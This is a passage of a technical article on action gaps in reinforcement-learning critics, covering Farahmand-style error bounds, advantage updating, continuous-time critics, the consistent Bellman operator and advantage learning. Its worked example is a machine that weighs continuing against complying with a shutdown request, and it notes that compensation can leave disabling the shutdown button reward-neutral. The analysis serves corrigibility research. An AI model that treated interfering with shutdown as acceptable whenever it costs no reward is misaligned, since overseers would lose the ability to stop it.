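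The theorem would give an exponent of 1.85 for ζ = 0.85, and Farahmand's plot of the gaps in this problem shows very few near zero. But the gaps may not fully explain the exponent. The largest error includes any error that both actions share, and a shared error can't change their order. The test also used a table, so it had none of the interference between states that function approximation causes.

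Hu and colleagues extended the theorem to any finite number of actions and to critics trained on a fixed set of recorded data. In their simulation, the state was a point in a square, the agent had two actions, and the critic was linear in six features. They trained it on 64 to 512 recorded steps, with 70 runs for each amount of data. Loss fell roughly as n^(−0.96), where n is the number of recorded steps. Their theory predicts 1/n for this kind of problem, although the value error falls only as 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the value error but quarters the loss. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) applies the same argument to agents that search for mathematical proofs. There, the loss is the reduction in the chance of finishing the proof, and mistakes at each step are weighted by the chance that the search is still running.

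These results depend on the error shrinking as data accumulate. Hu and colleagues assume that the data cover all the features and that the critic can represent the result of every Bellman update exactly, which a practical neural network may not be able to do.

Small gaps can also increase the agent's total loss while it is still learning by trial. To find out which action is worse, it has to keep trying both, and the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. In the earlier example, detecting a gap of one percentage point would take 20,000 attempts with the worse action and lose about 200 successes. Detecting a gap of ten points would take 200 attempts and lose only 20. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove bounds of this form for agents with linear critics.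 The main term in the total loss during learning grows as one over the smallest positive gap, and they construct problems on which no algorithm can avoid that dependence.

Where actions vary continuously, as with the force on a robot's joint, there is usually no gap, because actions near the best one are almost as good. In *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026) replace the gap with the rate at which value falls away from the best action. Suppose the true value of action a is 100 − a², and the critic's error is 30 + 0.2a. The constant 30 has no effect on the choice, but the slope of 0.2 moves the greedy action from 0 to 0.1, which lowers the true value by 0.01. Halving the slope would quarter that loss. If the error can instead jump between neighbouring actions, the loss in the worst case falls no faster than the value error.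 Wang, Blanchet and Glynn prove upper and lower bounds that match apart from a logarithmic factor in one borderline case. For continuous actions, the loss therefore depends mainly on how much the error differs between neighbouring actions.

### Average errors and the best possible exponent

The simple form of Farahmand's theorem needs a limit on the critic's largest error anywhere. Training on squared error controls an average, which can be small while a few states have large errors. Farahmand therefore proved a second version. If ε is the root-mean-square error, the exponent falls from 1 + ζ to

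2(1 + ζ) / (2 + ζ).

For ζ = 1, the exponent is 4/3 instead of 2, so cutting the error tenfold lowers the bound about 22-fold instead of a hundredfold. If ε is only the average absolute error, the exponent is 1 and large gaps no longer help.

The exponent also depends on how one averages the agent's mistakes. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, studies a method from robot navigation in which the critic learns only state values. To compare actions, the agent predicts where each one leads and scores it by the value of that state. Wrong choices lower the targets from which the critic learns next, and Kolomeytsev bounds this effect for a single update. If all scores are within ε of the correct ones, mistakes of up to 2ε occur in a share of at most c(2ε)^ζ of states. Their plain average therefore has the exponent 1 + ζ, as before. Their mean square is at most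 (2ε)² × c(2ε)^ζ, and taking the square root gives

√c (2ε)^(1+ζ/2).

The root mean square matters here because the next round of training minimises squared error.

Kolomeytsev then shows that no better exponent is possible for a single update. He constructs a row of states in which the gap rises steadily from zero, and a critic that undervalues the better outcome and overvalues the worse one by the same amount. The agent then chooses wrongly in exactly the states where the gap is below 2ε. If the gaps are spread evenly, the average loss is half the bound, so only the constant could be improved. The construction doesn't settle whether errors can be this damaging over a series of updates.

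### Ties

Farahmand's condition counts only positive gaps, so a state where both actions are equally good doesn't violate it. The agent loses nothing in that state, whichever action it picks.

Kolomeytsev has to treat ties differently because he measures gaps in the critic's provisional values, which change during training. Two actions with equal true values will usually have unequal provisional values, and taking the action with the lower provisional value lowers the learning target. His basic condition therefore includes gaps of zero. If the condition holds for arbitrarily small t with a positive ζ, it rules out ties in any state that occurs with positive probability.

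He also gives a version that allows exact ties among the optimal values in a share τ of states. The average effect on the targets is then at most

2ε × (τ + c(2ε + 2δ)^ζ),

where δ is the largest distance between the provisional and the optimal action values. As ε and δ shrink, the second term in the brackets vanishes but τ remains, so the bound is again only proportional to ε. In the example with evenly spread gaps, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, ties in a tenth of the states raise the bound for one update from 0.00004 to about 0.002.

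### Errors that never shrink

More training helps only if it reduces the error. Kolomeytsev describes a three-step problem in which an agent's scores for two actions stay wrong by η. The agent keeps losing almost 2γη even though its critic learns perfectly from unlimited data.

Let γ = 0.9 and η = 0.09. The agent first turns left or right. The left turn leads to a junction with two exits, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.82. The right turn leads to a single exit with a reward of 0.83. Each reward comes one step after the junction or the corresponding state on the right, so the two exits at the junction are worth 0.9 and 0.738. The agent's model of the rewards lowers the better exit's score by 0.09 and raises the worse exit's score by the same amount. The scores become 0.81 and 0.828, so the agent takes the worse exit.

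The critic then learns that the junction yields 0.738, which is correct for an agent that behaves this way. The right-hand side yields 0.747, so the agent stops turning left. It earns 0.672 in present value instead of 0.81, a loss of 0.138, which is close to the limit of 2γη = 0.162. Correcting the scores after training does not repair the first choice. With exact scores the agent would pick the good exit at the junction, but it still turns right because the value it learned for the junction reflects its earlier mistakes there.

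The 2ε rule holds in this example, since the gap at the junction is 0.162, which is less than 2η = 0.18. If the gap had been above 0.18, the same score error would not have changed the agent's choice.

### The right order with the wrong size

These theorems all bound lost reward, so once the actions are ranked correctly, they place no further limit on errors in the size of the gap. The critic that is accurate to within 0.9 always chooses correctly for the machine, but it may value continuing anywhere from 99.1 to 100.9 and complying from 97.1 to 98.9. The true gap is 2, but the estimated gap can be anywhere from 0.2 to 3.8. Compensation calculated from these estimates could be as little as a tenth of the correct amount or nearly double it.

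Greater accuracy narrows that range, but more slowly than it reduces the loss. In the example with evenly spread gaps, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the bound on lost reward from 0.04 to 0.0004, but cuts the largest possible error in an estimated gap only from 0.2 to 0.02. Hu and colleagues note that their fast rate applies to the loss from acting on the estimates, but not to estimating how much a given policy is worth, where the error typically falls as 1/√n. With a hundred times as much data, an agent's loss might fall a hundredfold while the error in such a value falls tenfold. A compensation term is a difference between two such values, so unless their errors cancel, its error shrinks at the slower rate.

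A bound on lost reward is also limited when actions are exactly tied, because any choice between them counts as harmless. Such a choice loses no reward, but compensation deliberately creates ties between outcomes that people do not regard as equivalent, such as disabling the shutdown button and leaving it alone when interfering loses no reward.

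## Learning advantages on their own scale

An agent that acts a hundred times a second may lose only 0.01 from one wrong action in a state with a value of 100. If it keeps acting wrongly, it loses about 1 per second, and that rate hardly depends on how often it acts. The first remedy for vanishing action gaps was to have the critic learn this rate and store it separately from the state value. This changes the unit in which the critic stores the difference between actions but leaves the task and the true values unchanged.

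### Advantage updating

Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, gave the critic two functions to learn. One is the state value V(s). The other is the advantage divided by the length of the time step, δt:

A(s,a) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / δt.

In the example, δt is 0.01, so the right action has A = 0 and the wrong one has A = −1. An error of 0.1 is much larger than the gap in Q but only a tenth of the gap in A.

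Baird had considered learning a simpler pair of functions, V and the change in value that each action brings, but this can fail even when the estimates are stored in a table. In his eight-state counterexample, one action always gives a reward of 2 and the other always gives 1. From certain starting estimates, a cycle of 28 updates returns every estimate to its starting value, and the critic repeatedly ranks the worst policy as the best.

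Advantage updating changes V only when the highest advantage in the state changes. Write A_max(s) for that highest advantage, and suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward R over the step and arrives in s′. The updates are:

1. Move A(s,a) a fraction α of the way towards A_max(s) + (R + γ^δt V(s′) − V(s)) / δt.
2. If this has changed A_max(s), change V(s) by β/α times the same amount.
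3. Separately, and as often as desired, pick a state and a random action in it, and subtract a fraction ω of A_max from that action's advantage. This is normalisation.

Suppose V(s) is 100, the two stored advantages are 0 and −0.5, α is 0.5 and δt is 0.01. The agent tries the second action and finds that R + γ^δt V(s′) is 99.99. The difference of −0.01, divided by δt, gives a target of −1, so the stored advantage moves from −0.5 to −0.75. The highest advantage, A_max, is still 0, so V doesn't change. The agent then takes the first action and finds that R + γ^δt V(s′) is 100.01. The target is 1, so the advantage rises from 0 to 0.5, and A_max rises with it. If β is 0.005, V goes up to 100.005. Normalisation then brings A_max back towards zero.

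Without normalisation, the advantages in one state could all drift up to around 1,000 while those in another stayed near zero. The ranking within each state would not change, but a network would have to fit large differences between states and small ones between actions, which is the same problem as with Q. However, normalising one action at a time can reverse a ranking. If two actions have advantages of 0.5 and 0.4, ω is 0.5 and the update picks the better action, its advantage drops to 0.25, below the other's, and later learning has to restore the order.

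For a table, Baird proves that the learning updates alone lead to the optimal policy, and that normalisation alone brings A_max to zero. He leaves the proof for both together to a later paper, although his comparison of algorithms lists the method as guaranteed to converge. The proof for the learning updates also shows that if β = αδt, the quantity V + (A − A_max)δt changes at every update exactly as Q would. In a table with those rates, the learning updates are therefore Q-learning in other units, so any gain must come from function approximation or different learning rates.

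### The reported speed-up

Baird tested the method on a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The state is a number x, the action u is the speed at which x changes, and reward arrives at a rate of −x² − u². The agent should bring x to zero without moving too fast. With continuous time and no discounting, the best action is u = −x and V(x) = −x². For short steps,

Q(x,u) ≈ −x² − δt(x + u)², whereas A(x,u) ≈ −(x + u)².

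All the information about the action sits in the second term of Q, which fades as δt shrinks. The advantage keeps its shape.

He ran 100 learners of each kind side by side until the average error in the learned policy, measured as the ratio of u to x, fell below 0.001.

| Time step δt | Steps needed by Q-learning | Steps needed by advantage updating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 196 | 1.9 |
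| 0.1 | 239 | 214 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 9,032 | 216 | 42 |
| 0.00001 | 1,032,482 | 216 | 4,780 |
| 0.0000003 | 34,678,545 | 216 | about 160,500 |

The abstract of *Advantage Updating* gives a speed-up of more than 100,000 times over Q-learning for problems with "noise or small time steps". Only the shortest time step tested supports that figure, and the Q-learning result there is an average over 10 learners instead of 100. At a step about three times as long, the ratio is below 50,000. When Baird added noise to the reward at δt = 0.1, advantage updating was at most about seven times faster. He tuned Q-learning's learning rates more finely than those of his own method, so careless tuning doesn't explain why Q-learning was slower.

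Learning speed also looks different when measured in simulated time rather than steps. At short time steps, Q-learning needed roughly 10/δt steps, or about 10 units of simulated time regardless of step length. Advantage updating needed 216 steps, which at the shortest setting is less than a ten-thousandth of a unit. It could learn so quickly because the simulation drew a new random state at every step. A real machine would hardly have moved in that time and would have seen almost none of its possible states. The formulas for Q, V and A could also represent the true functions exactly, so the experiment provides little evidence about critics that are too coarse to fit the values.

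Harmon, Baird and Klopf (1994), in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, tried a harder problem, in which a missile chases a plane. Each player controls its own acceleration in two dimensions, and the penalty for accelerating is twice as large for the plane as for the missile. The ordinary form of advantage updating was too unstable to produce meaningful results. A second form worked, using gradient descent to reduce the squared errors in two equations that the true V and A must satisfy. One equation requires consistency between successive states, and the other requires A_max = 0.

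They did the same for Q-learning and compared the methods at four time steps, from 0.05 down to 0.00005. After 40,000 learning steps, averaged over ten runs, the gradient form of advantage updating had the smallest policy error at every time step, although they had optimised learning rates only for Q-learning. At the two shortest time steps, one form of Q-learning did best with a learning rate of zero, which meant its weights never changed. In a run of several million steps, advantage updating found the correct policy, while Q-learning never improved on its random starting weights. The plane also learned a manoeuvre that pilots use, turning briefly towards the missile to end up further away.

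Q-learning still failed with gradient descent, so the rescaling mattered, though rescaling alone had not produced a stable method. The gradient form needs two independent samples of the next state whenever the environment is random, which usually requires a simulator.

### Dueling networks and Deep Advantage Updating

In 2015, Ziyu Wang and colleagues revived the idea of splitting Q in deep learning with dueling networks, which have one output for the state value and others for the advantages, and add the two to obtain Q. Tallec and colleagues point out that training then treats the sum as an ordinary Q-function. The advantages are not multiplied by δt in the sum, so at a hundred actions a second their outputs must still learn a difference of 0.01.

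Deep Advantage Updating, the method that Tallec and colleagues built for short time steps, puts the factor back. One network learns V, another learns A, and

Q(s,a) = V(s) + δt A(s,a).

This equation allows more than one A for the same Q. With δt = 0.01, a state value of 100 and advantages of 0 and −1 give action values of 100 and 99.99. A state value of 90 and advantages of 1,000 and 999 give the same action values. In the second case, the difference of 1 is again small relative to the numbers being compared, and an error of 0.1% in each advantage could wipe it out. The best action must therefore have an advantage of exactly zero. With that condition, a correct Q determines both V and A.

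Baird had pushed the advantages towards this condition with a separate update. Tallec and colleagues build it into the formula, in a way that they took from dueling networks. Their network produces a raw score Ā(s,a), and

A(s,a) = Ā(s,a) − Ā(s,a*),

where a* is the action with the highest raw score. Every action in the state loses the same amount, so the subtraction can't change their order. When actions are continuous, a third network learns to propose a*.

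Both V and A learn from the same error:

(r(s,a)δt + γ^δt V(s′) − V(s)) / δt − A(s,a).

The bracket shrinks in proportion to δt, so dividing by δt leaves an error that does not shrink with it. The learning rates, however, have to be proportional to δt. An agent that acts a hundred times as often makes a hundred times as many updates per second, so each update has to be a hundred times smaller for the parameters to change at the same speed in real time. Tallec and colleagues prove that no other power of δt works for learning along a continuous path through the states. As δt goes to zero, the parameters never leave their starting values if the rates shrink faster than δt, and they can grow without bound in an arbitrarily short time if the rates shrink more slowly.

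Baird kept his learning rates constant at the shortest time steps, which worked with randomly drawn states. Under the scaling in Deep Advantage Updating, the number of updates grows as time steps get shorter, and the real time spent learning should stay the same.

Exploration needs a similar fix. Many agents explore by occasionally taking a random action. If an agent draws a new random action a thousand times a second, the effects of those actions largely cancel out, and as the time step shrinks to zero, the agent follows a fixed path. Tallec and colleagues instead add noise that changes gradually, so the agent favors one direction long enough to reach new states.

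Tallec and colleagues compared Deep Advantage Updating with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a continuous-control method whose scores had become worse or more erratic at short time steps. Averaged over five runs, Deep Advantage Updating performed reasonably at every time step tested on Pendulum, Bipedal Walker and Ant. The Cartpole results were again too noisy to show whether it helped. The Half-Cheetah results were also unclear, because its own scores seemed to vary with the time step. They suggest this is likely because the Half-Cheetah robot can settle into several poor ways of moving, such as walking on its head or its back. V then jumps at the boundary between one way of moving and another, but the theory requires V to be smooth.

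Both methods used a discount adjusted to the time step, and a version of DDPG with rescaled rewards and learning rates did slightly worse than the one in the main comparison. These adjustments alone therefore don't explain the difference between the methods. But the scores all measure the reward the agent earned, so they don't show whether the learned advantages had the right size.

### Rescaling and noise

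The proofs for Deep Advantage Updating assume an environment without randomness. In environments with randomness, rescaling the advantage has a limit, which Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*.

In one of their examples, the state is a position. One action holds it still, and the other pushes it along at 10 units a second while random jolts knock it back and forth. The reward rate equals the position, and the episode lasts 10 seconds. If the agent starts at zero, moves for one time step of length δt and then stands still, its position is 10δt on average, with a standard deviation of √δt. The jolts partly cancel, so they add up more slowly than a steady push. The agent then earns reward at that rate for about 10 seconds. Ignoring discounting, it gains about 100δt on average over standing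 still throughout, with a standard deviation of about 10√δt.

| δt | Mean gain | Standard deviation | Both divided by δt | Both divided by √δt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 100 and 100 | 10 and 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 and 1,000 | 1 and 10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 and 10,000 | 0.1 and 10 |

Dividing by δt, as advantage updating does, keeps the mean at 100 but lets the spread grow without limit as δt shrinks. Dividing by √δt keeps the spread at 10, but the mean shrinks toward zero. With either divisor, the ratio of mean to spread falls from 1 to 0.01, so detecting the mean takes ten thousand times as many independent trials. Rescaling makes the difference easier for a network to represent, but it doesn't increase the information in a single trial. When Wiltzer and colleagues estimated the rescaled mean by simulation, their estimates varied widely around the correct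 value of 100.

Their theorems show that, in general, the gap between two actions' mean returns shrinks in proportion to δt. Under fairly broad conditions, the distance between the full distributions of returns shrinks at least as fast as √δt, and in some environments no faster. In an environment without randomness, the two gaps are equal.

This matters to distributional reinforcement learning, in which the critic learns the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only their mean. Wiltzer and colleagues wanted a version of the advantage for such critics, which they call the superiority. The obvious definition is the return after taking an action minus the return from following the policy, but nobody can observe both returns in the same run. Treating them as independent can produce nonzero differences even when the action changes nothing. For example, if the action and the policy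 behave identically and each yields 0 or 100 with equal chances, the difference between independent draws could be −100, 0 or 100.

They therefore pair the outcomes of the two distributions by rank, worst with worst and best with best, and take the differences. Identical behaviour always gives a difference of zero. The mean of the superiority is still Q − V, and dividing the superiority by √δt keeps the distributions of different actions distinct as steps get shorter. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of actions, whether the agent uses the mean or a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes.

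Wiltzer and colleagues tested the critics on option trading, where an agent repeatedly decides whether to exercise a financial option now or wait. They fitted the price models to data from ten stocks, used separate data for training and evaluation, and ran ten random seeds. When the aim was the highest average return, the critic that learned the superiority divided by √δt did best at all but the two lowest decision frequencies, where it came close to the best. It beat Deep Advantage Updating, an ordinary distributional critic and a version of itself that divided by δt. A hybrid that used √δt for the spread and δt for the mean performed inconsistently and sometimes poorly.

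The three methods that estimated the advantage on the δt scale behaved almost identically, which suggests that inflated noise was their common problem. Wiltzer and colleagues think the frequencies were low enough for small means to remain learnable, but high enough for noise to spoil estimates of the larger, rescaled means. If so, the methods' ranking could change at higher frequencies. The evidence also covers only trading returns on one kind of two-action task. A critic on the √δt scale can lead to good action choices even when its estimate of the mean difference is poor.

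### Later critics on the continuous-time scale

The same mismatch affects the TD error, where the part that reveals a wrong value shrinks like δt and the noise only like √δt. Nguyen (2026) points out in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* that squaring this error for training makes the useful part proportional to δt² and the noise proportional to δt. With equal constants and δt = 0.01, the noise is a hundred times larger, so the squared error that training minimizes is mostly noise. Earlier methods dealt with this by learning V and the advantage rate together under extra conditions, which made training difficult. In Nguyen's experiments, these methods did worse than standard discrete-time ones even with irregular time steps, which should favor continuous-time methods.

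His remedy is to alternate. With V held fixed, the critic fits the advantage rate by ordinary regression, so that noise averages out over many samples. It then updates the state value, in the simplest version by

new V(s) = V(s) + τ × (highest A(s,a) in the state),

where τ is a small number that doesn't depend on δt. At the optimum the highest rate is zero and V stops changing. The usual update, which sets V to the highest Q, would move it by only δt times that rate and would come to a standstill as steps got shorter. In the final algorithm, a single network learns the sum V + A. Nguyen reports better results than earlier methods of both kinds on simulated control tasks, and a 21% profit over one quarter in a trading task, nearly twice that of the next-best method.

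Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm*, also use one critic, but derive it from an equation of its own. If λ is the rate at which value is discounted per second, their critic estimates

V(s) + A(s,a)/λ.

Averaging this over the policy's actions gives V, since the policy's average advantage is zero, so the critic doesn't need a second network for V. Its action-dependent part also doesn't shrink with δt.

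The noise remains, and their error bound shows its effect. Shorter time steps bring the sampled data closer to the continuous problem, so the discretization error falls in proportion to δt. But with a fixed number of samples, one part of the statistical error grows as 1/√δt. Cutting the time step a hundredfold makes that part ten times larger, and bringing it back down takes about a hundred times as many samples. Past some point, acting and measuring more often can make the learned policy worse. The bound holds for linear critics under strong conditions, including that the actions don't affect the amount of randomness and that the best action varies smoothly with the state.

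Other researchers have applied the advantage rate to related problems. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) uses it to calculate how a small change in a policy alters the total reward. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) looks for conditions under which the reward lost during learning stays bounded as decisions become more frequent. Halving the time step doubles the number of decisions in the same period, so a bound that grows with that number eventually becomes too loose to be useful.

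When accurate, these critics all rank the actions the same way, but their gaps differ greatly in size. In the state worth 100, where a wrong action loses 0.01, the gap is 0.01 in an ordinary Q-function, 1 in Nguyen's critic, and 10 in Yao and colleagues' critic with λ = 0.1. The conversion between them is exact because δt and λ are known. Converting to the loss from a single action shrinks errors along with the gap, so an error of 0.1 in the advantage rate becomes an error of 0.001 in that loss. Compensation for the loss would be a thousand times too large if it were set from the third critic's gap without conversion.

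## The consistent Bellman operator and advantage learning

Baird's advantage updating stores the differences between actions in a separate function. A critic can instead keep a single Q-function and widen the gaps within it, using an update that lowers the values of worse actions. Bellemare and colleagues argue that these values can be lowered because the ordinary Q-value of a bad action describes behaviour that no fixed policy would produce.

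### Cake once or cake always

Their example has two states. In the first, an agent chooses again and again whether to eat cake. Eating earns a reward of 1, but half the time it moves the agent to a bad state that it can never leave. Abstaining earns nothing and changes nothing. The bad state is worth −2(1 + ε)/γ, where ε is a small positive number, so cake does slightly more harm than good. If V is the value of the first state, eating is worth

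1 + γ × (½V − ½ × 2(1 + ε)/γ) = ½γV − ε.

The best policy is never to eat, which makes V zero. Abstaining is then worth 0 and eating is worth −ε, so the action gap is ε.

But −ε is the value of eating cake once and never again. The Bellman operator assumes the best action from the next step onwards, so an agent that eats and gets away with it will supposedly abstain from then on. An agent whose critic wrongly ranks cake first does nothing of the kind. It comes back to the same choice with the same critic and eats again. The value W of always eating satisfies W = ½γW − ε, which gives

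W = −ε / (1 − γ/2).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, eating once loses 0.1 and always eating loses 0.18. A critic that overvalues cake by just over 0.1 is enough to make the agent always eat. If the critic stored W as the value of cake, the gap would be ε/(1 − γ/2), or 0.18. The best policy would stay the same, and the critic could make larger errors before the agent chose wrongly.

### The consistent Bellman operator

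Doing this in full would mean that, for every state and action, the critic had to value a policy that takes that action on every later visit to that state, however long afterwards. Bellemare and colleagues saw no useful update that would achieve this, so they settled for looking one step ahead. If an action leads straight back to the same state, their consistent Bellman operator assumes that the agent takes it again. If it leads anywhere else, the operator assumes the best next action, as usual:

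T_C Q(s,a) = the expected value of r + γ × (Q(s,a) if s′ = s, and V(s′) otherwise).

Here V(s′) is the highest Q-value in s′. Let TQ(s,a) stand for the result of the ordinary Bellman update. The two results differ only when the agent stays where it is, which happens with probability P(s|s,a). In that case the consistent operator uses Q(s,a) where the ordinary one uses V(s). So

T_C Q(s,a) = TQ(s,a) − γP(s|s,a) × (V(s) − Q(s,a)).

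The consistent Bellman operator subtracts nothing from the value of the best action, because that action's Q-value equals V(s). It lowers the value of every other action by a fraction of the current gap, V(s) − Q(s, a), and this fraction is larger the more likely the action is to leave the agent in the same state.

In the earlier example, a machine gets 100 by continuing and 98 by complying with a shutdown request that loses a fifth of one step's work. Suppose the same request arrives at every step, so that complying always leads back to the same choice. Under the consistent operator, the value of complying then settles at 80, which is what the machine would get if it complied every time (at 8 a step, 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80). Continuing is still worth 100, so the gap grows from 2 to 20.

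### Advantage learning

Few agents return to exactly the same state, and a neural network that sees the state as a screenful of pixels has no reliable way of telling whether they have. Advantage learning avoids the question by making the same deduction everywhere, with a constant α of at least 0 and less than 1:

T_AL Q(s,a) = TQ(s,a) − α × (V(s) − Q(s,a)).

The consistent operator is the special case in which α varies from one state and action to another and equals γP(s|s,a).

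Bellemare and colleagues adapted this formula from an update that Baird had proposed in his 1999 doctoral thesis for problems in continuous time. Baird's version sets the new value to

V(s) + (TQ(s,a) − V(s)) / K,

where K is proportional to the time step. With K = 1 − α, the two versions end up at the same values but reach them differently. If K is 0.1, Baird's version magnifies the difference between actions tenfold in a single update, along with any noise in it, so a reward that happens to be 1 too high raises the target by 10. In the newer version it raises the target by 1, and the gap grows over many updates. Bellemare and colleagues believe this makes their version more stable in practice.

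### How much wider the gap becomes

The final gap follows from one line of algebra. Suppose the state values have already settled at their optimal level. Let G be the true gap between the best action and some worse one, and g the gap that the critic currently stores. One round of advantage learning puts the worse action at its true distance G below the best and then takes off another αg, so

new g = G + αg.

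For the machine, with G = 2 and α = 0.9, the stored gap goes from 2 to 3.8, then to 5.42, and so on in ever smaller steps. It stops growing when g = G + αg, which means

g = G / (1 − α).

The same argument for the consistent operator gives

g = G / (1 − γP(s|s,a)).

With P = ½, this is the gap in the cake example.

| α | Gap multiplied by | Stored value of continuing | Stored value of complying |
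|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | −100 |

Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming*, proved the formula for tables with exact updates. They also covered α = 1, where the gap grows by G in every round and the values of worse actions fall without limit, though the greedy policy still ends up optimal. Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022), in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, measured an average gap of 163.33 in an 11-state chain with α = 0.99, compared with 1.65 under the Bellman operator. This is close to the hundredfold increase the formula predicts.

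By the 2ε rule, a gap of 20 tolerates errors of up to 10 in each estimate, while a gap of 2 tolerates errors of only up to 1. This benefit assumes that the errors don't grow with the gap.

The drawback is that the stored value of a worse action no longer measures how much reward the action brings. Under the consistent operator, the value still has a meaning, because it is the value of repeating the action for as long as the agent stays in the same state. Advantage learning with α = 0.9 also assigns complying a value of 80, but it would do so even if the request came only once, when complying is worth 98 and every policy available to the machine is worth more than 80. With α = 0.99, the stored value is −100, although the machine never receives a negative reward. Bellemare and colleagues leave open whether advantage learning has a probabilistic interpretation.

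The two operators also differ in how they handle short time steps, which shrink the true gap in proportion to their length. Suppose the wrong action in some state loses 0.01 at a hundred actions a second and 0.001 at a thousand, the discount is 0.9 per second, and the agent has about a 1% chance of leaving the state in each hundredth of a second. The consistent operator divides the first gap by about 0.011 and the second by about 0.0011, so both become about 0.9. As steps get shorter, the agent becomes more likely to stay in the same state, which almost exactly offsets the shrinking gap. Advantage learning with a fixed α of 0.9 multiplies both gaps by ten, to 0.1 and 0.01, so they still vanish as steps get shorter. To prevent that, 1 − α has to shrink with the time step, as K does in Baird's version.

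### Why the state values survive

An update that deliberately stores wrong values for most actions might be expected to ruin the right ones too, since each estimate feeds into others. Bellemare and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen to a modified update T′ if, for some α of at least 0 and less than 1, it meets two conditions for every Q, state and action:

1. T′Q(s,a) ≤ TQ(s,a)
2. T′Q(s,a) ≥ TQ(s,a) − α × (V(s) − Q(s,a))

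The new value may therefore be lower than the Bellman update, but always by less than the stored gap. Advantage learning subtracts the largest amount the conditions allow. The consistent Bellman operator satisfies these conditions with α = γ.

The theorem guarantees two properties when such an update is applied exactly and repeatedly to a table, from any starting point. The operator is optimality-preserving, meaning that the highest value in each state converges to the optimal state value and the values of suboptimal actions stay below it. It is also gap-increasing, meaning that in the long run every stored gap is at least as large as the true one. *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) still evaluates its new operator by these two properties.

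The proof starts from the action that currently has the highest value in a state. Its stored gap is zero, so the two conditions require it to receive the ordinary Bellman update. V(s) can therefore fall in any round by at most γ times the largest fall in any state in the previous round. These bounds shrink like γ, γ², γ³, so the sum of the remaining possible falls tends to zero. Condition 1 also keeps every estimate at or below what ordinary updates would have produced, so the state values are bounded above. They therefore converge to a limit no higher than the optimal value.

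Condition 2 shows that the limit isn't too low either. Let d be the amount by which an action's one-step value, r + γV(s′) on average, falls short of V(s) once the state values have settled. The action's stored gap is then at most

d + αd + α²d + … = d / (1 − α).

A stored gap is never negative, so d can't be negative, and no action has a one-step value above V(s). By condition 1, at least one action has a one-step value equal to V(s). The settled V(s) therefore equals the highest expected value of r + γV(s′) over all actions, and only the optimal state values solve that equation.

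The requirement that α be less than 1 matters most when the critic starts out wrong. Suppose the same request arrives at every step and the machine's critic initially values complying 10 above continuing, the better action. Advantage learning then lowers the value of continuing, but each update also gives continuing its true lead of 2. With α = 0.9, the wrong lead therefore shrinks from 10 to 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, then to 4.3 and 1.87, and continuing moves ahead in the fourth round. The ordinary Bellman operator needs only one round. With α = 1.5, the wrong lead would keep growing, from 10 to 13 and then 17.5. The machine would always comply, and its state value would settle at 80 instead of 100. Bellemare and colleagues show that breaking either condition, by raising a value above the Bellman update or by deducting more than the whole gap, can lead to the wrong state values even in a problem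 with one state.

The theorem does not guarantee that the values of worse actions converge. For example, an update that applies advantage learning with α = 0.9 when the stored gap is 10 or less, and the ordinary Bellman update when it is larger, meets both conditions. For the machine, the gap climbs through 2, 3.8, 5.4, 6.9, 8.2, 9.4 and 10.4, then drops back to 2, and the cycle repeats. Continuing stays at 100 and always ranks first, while the stored value of complying moves between 98 and 89.6. In the long run, the conditions only guarantee that each gap stays between G and G/(1 − α), which here means a stored value for complying of between 80 and 98.

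The usual convergence proof needs a contraction, an operator that shrinks the largest difference between any two tables each time it is applied. Advantage learning isn't one. If the critic overvalues both complying and the next state by 1 and undervalues continuing by 1, then with γ and α both at 0.9 the next estimate for complying is off by 0.9 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.7, nearly triple the original error, although the error dies away later. The consistent operator is a contraction. Each next-state value it uses is either one entry of the table or the highest of several, and neither can change by more than the largest change in the table, which the discount then shrinks. The operator therefore has a fixed point, and Lu, Squillante and Wu (2018) are mistaken when they state in *A Family of Robust Stochastic Operators for Reinforcement Learning* that it has none.

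### Persistent and lazy updates

The conditions leave room for very different updates. Persistent advantage learning suits agents that act many times a second and gain little by constantly switching actions. It computes two values and keeps the higher:

T_PAL Q(s,a) = the larger of T_AL Q(s,a) and the expected value of r + γQ(s′,a).

The second value assumes that the agent repeats the action in the next state, so an action that looks bad now loses little if it would be nearly the best choice there. Suppose γ and α are both 0.9, and an action's value is 10 below the best in the current state but only 1 below it in the next. Advantage learning subtracts 9 from the action's value, while the persistent version subtracts 0.9.

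Bellemare and colleagues offer the lazy operator as a curiosity. It leaves a stored value unchanged if the Bellman update would raise it by no more than a fraction α of the distance to the highest value in the state. Otherwise it applies the Bellman update. For the machine, with continuing at 100 and α = 0.9, any stored value for complying between 80 and 98 stays unchanged, while a value of 50 becomes 98. The final gap can therefore be anywhere from 2 to 20, depending on the critic's initial values. The theorem also covers this operator, so the machine makes the right choice in every case.

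### The bicycle

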